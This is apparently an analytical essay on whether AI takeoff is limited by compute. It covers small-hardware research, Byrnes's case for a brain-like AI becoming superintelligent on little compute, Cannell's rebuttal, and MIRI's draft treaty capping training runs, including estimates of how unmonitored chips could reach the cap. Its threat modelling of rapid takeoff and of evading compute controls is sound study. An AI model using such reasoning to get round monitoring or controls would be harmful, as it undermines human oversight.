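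This is good evidence that a handful of chips is enough to settle some important design questions. But the predictions held over only about a tenfold increase in size. Beyond that, they depended heavily on which runs the researchers happened to sample. The method also doesn't work for comparing training data, because two models with the same loss may differ in ability if they learned from different text.

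Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun train a model with 124 million parameters on eight H100s. At least one of their discoveries has carried over to models thousands of times larger. One contestant invented the optimizer Muon during the speedrun, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

The contest still has room for large gains. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in October, a bigger improvement than all earlier ones since 2025 combined. The method gives the model hints from n-grams, short runs of consecutive tokens in existing text. It may help large models much less, since they have already learned most of what can be learned from short runs of text.

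AI agents are getting better at this kind of work. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that focuses on optimizers. Claude Fable 5 did best, and in about nine days it closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Kimi K3 closed 52%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had closed 12% in a run that was still going.

So a few chips are already enough to find modest improvements, but the models that are best at AI research don't fit on them. If the models that fit on a gaming card stay six months to a year behind the frontier, a card might run one as good as Fable 5 at this contest sometime in 2027. The card could then run both the model and its small experiments, though running them at the same time would slow both. Training a capable successor on the card would still take centuries at today's compute requirements.

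### The case that a different kind of AI would need little compute

Everything so far concerns large language models and similar systems. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in a 2025 series on "foom and doom" that these are the wrong kind of AI for this question. He expects a different kind to reach human level and go far beyond it on very little hardware.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything else. The design must be fairly simple, because people have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. It has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people later used the same brain, unmodified, to invent farming, science and rockets.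 Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so Byrnes thinks a much better way to learn has yet to be discovered.

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming card could run an AI based on this algorithm at human speed, and that training it would take a thousandth of the compute that companies used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this comes to 2 × 10²² FLOP, which eight B200s could do in 24 days. Spread over the 10⁹ seconds in thirty years of life, it implies that a brain does the equivalent of

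2 × 10²² FLOP ÷ 10⁹ seconds = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

That is close to the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range. At Carlsmith's middle figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, thirty years of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or a little over three years on the eight chips. Much of the disagreement between Byrnes and his critics therefore comes from a 50-fold difference in estimates of how much computation a brain does.

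Byrnes also expects that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to become superintelligent, which he thinks will take zero to two years. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player is hard, but getting it from there to far beyond any person takes little more than extra training. If he is right, takeoff will be fast even if the AI never improves its own code. Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, which would cost about $300,000, so Zoellner would lose the $1 million bet.

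Nate Soares of MIRI makes a related argument from the brain's power use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one H100 GPU draws up to 700, so human-level thought can't in principle require a data centre's worth of energy. Human learning can't either, since 20 watts for 20 years is about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which eight B200s use in under three weeks.

This argument is sound about what physics allows, but watts are a poor measure of calculation. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does about 35 times as much calculation per joule as an H100. An AI might need chips that don't exist yet to match that. The 20 watts also leave out evolution's search for the brain's design, so they don't indicate how much compute researchers would need to find an equally good one.

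One commenter on Byrnes's essay raised the problem of memory. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 3,000 gaming cards. A computer might not need a parameter for every connection, but Byrnes's guess can be right only if it needs a tiny fraction of that number.

### The case that compute sets the pace

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics processors and AI, also starts from the brain but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that in a young field, engineers can make a machine faster, smaller and more economical all at once. As the field matures, they run out of such improvements, and improving one measure makes another worse. Cannell thinks the brain is already close to that point. If so, no program can make a mind vastly more capable than ours on the same resources, intelligence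 will keep requiring predictable amounts of compute, and progress will be mostly smooth. He considers a foom within hours or days possible but unlikely.

Cannell thinks people pulled ahead of other animals because language let them pool what they had learned, not because they had a better algorithm. Our brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat larger and trained for longer. He thinks a change like language happens only once. He adds that with each year that hardware improves without a foom, the rest of civilisation also becomes more capable, so an AI would need greater abilities to overtake it.

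Commenters found weak points in this argument. A chimpanzee's brain is presumably efficient too, yet the slightly different human brain is far more capable. Farming and industry each brought another leap in human capability, long after language. Einstein's brain used about as much energy as anyone's, but he achieved much more in physics than most people, so software seems to matter a lot even on fixed hardware. Cannell answers that exceptional people owe much of their lead to starting early and concentrating for longer. That may be partly true, but an AI could also start early and concentrate for longer.

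Cannell's efficiency argument, if right, limits how far an AI on a brain's worth of hardware could exceed a person, but it doesn't show that human-level AI needs a data centre. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, one H100 at top speed does as much calculation as a brain, and a handful of H100s is ordinary hardware.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, also held in May 2026 that compute requirements constrain takeoff. Evidence from language models supports this view better than the biological evidence does, because the largest gains from better algorithms have appeared at large scale. But this evidence is about language models, which Byrnes expects another kind of AI to replace.

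### What would separate the two views

A direct test would be to find a learning algorithm whose loss falls much faster with compute than the Transformer's. Byrnes points out that the Transformer's curve differs from that of the LSTM before it, so a new algorithm could change the curve again. A small group could detect such a change with a few chips, using the methods of Lourie and colleagues. So far, alternatives such as Mamba and RWKV have roughly matched the Transformer without clearly beating it. One commenter concluded that most gains come from scale, and another replied that the designs might all share the same flaw.

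It would also help to know whether small models can progress on their own, since the lag on gaming cards is short partly because developers of small models imitate large ones. If small models kept improving after the large ones had stopped, that would favour Byrnes, whereas a stall would favour Cannell and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Byrnes's view of language models is easier to check. He says they will never be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and that they can't go beyond human knowledge. The evidence so far is against the second claim. In the same essay, he used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproven despite a $1 million prize, as an example of a problem that can go unsolved for a long time and still have an elegant answer. In November 2026, AI helped to prove it. This makes it more likely that language models will reach superintelligence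 before a simpler and better algorithm does, or will find that algorithm themselves, though it isn't evidence against such an algorithm existing.

The absence of any warning so far is weak evidence against him, because he expects the new kind of AI to look like a minor academic interest until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, perhaps 5 to 25 years from now. But researchers at many universities and small companies have had a few good chips for years, and each year that none of them finds the algorithm makes it a little less likely to be simple.

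### A cap on training compute

The disagreement matters for any treaty that relies on counting chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep, outside a monitored facility, more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, so a secret run on them would take about five years to reach the cap.

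The draft also restricts research on AI algorithms, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They give three reasons for the restriction. First, the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so the same protection would require monitoring ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. They doubt governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Second, progress can jump without warning, as it did with the Transformer, which they count as about two years of ordinary progress at once. Third, a different kind of AI might need far less compute from the start.

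Forethought replies to the first reason that if most past gains depended on ever larger training runs, capping the size of runs would also slow the fall in compute requirements. In that case, a hard cap would work better than the draft assumes, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

The table shows how long it would take before a year of computing on unmonitored hardware could match what a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today.

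| Yearly fall in compute needed | 16 H100s | One RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (MIRI's lower estimate for imitators) | 7 months | 2 years |
| 3-fold (the draft's assumption) | 1.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.9-fold (progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP since 2017) | 2.5 years | 9 years |
| 1.15-fold (the same, without the Transformer) | 12 years | 44 years |

The last row is probably the fairest reading of the pre-training data, since everybody already has the Transformer. But it is too optimistic as a forecast because it leaves out better training data and post-training. The treaty would also leave existing models in use, and a violator could train a small model on those models' answers, as imitators do now.

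Forethought also concludes that governments can slow progress in algorithms by limiting compute, but can't easily do so while compute keeps growing. This counts against *AI 2040*, a policy proposal that would slow that progress while letting training runs grow from about 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. If larger runs make good algorithms more valuable and easier to notice, researchers are likely to find them anyway.

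Current AI's dependence on large amounts of compute doesn't rule out danger from a different kind of AI that might need much less. If Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10²² FLOP is right, 16 H100s outside any monitored facility could train a human-level AI in about five weeks, using a fiftieth of the compute allowed under the cap. The only remaining obstacle would be the restrictions on research, which the draft allows governments to extend to other kinds of AI if they "seem likely to lead to ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Byrnes expects that to become apparent at most two years in advance. He also thinks it hopeless to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish their code, and expects that tens of thousands of groups and individuals could train such an AI once the method was known.
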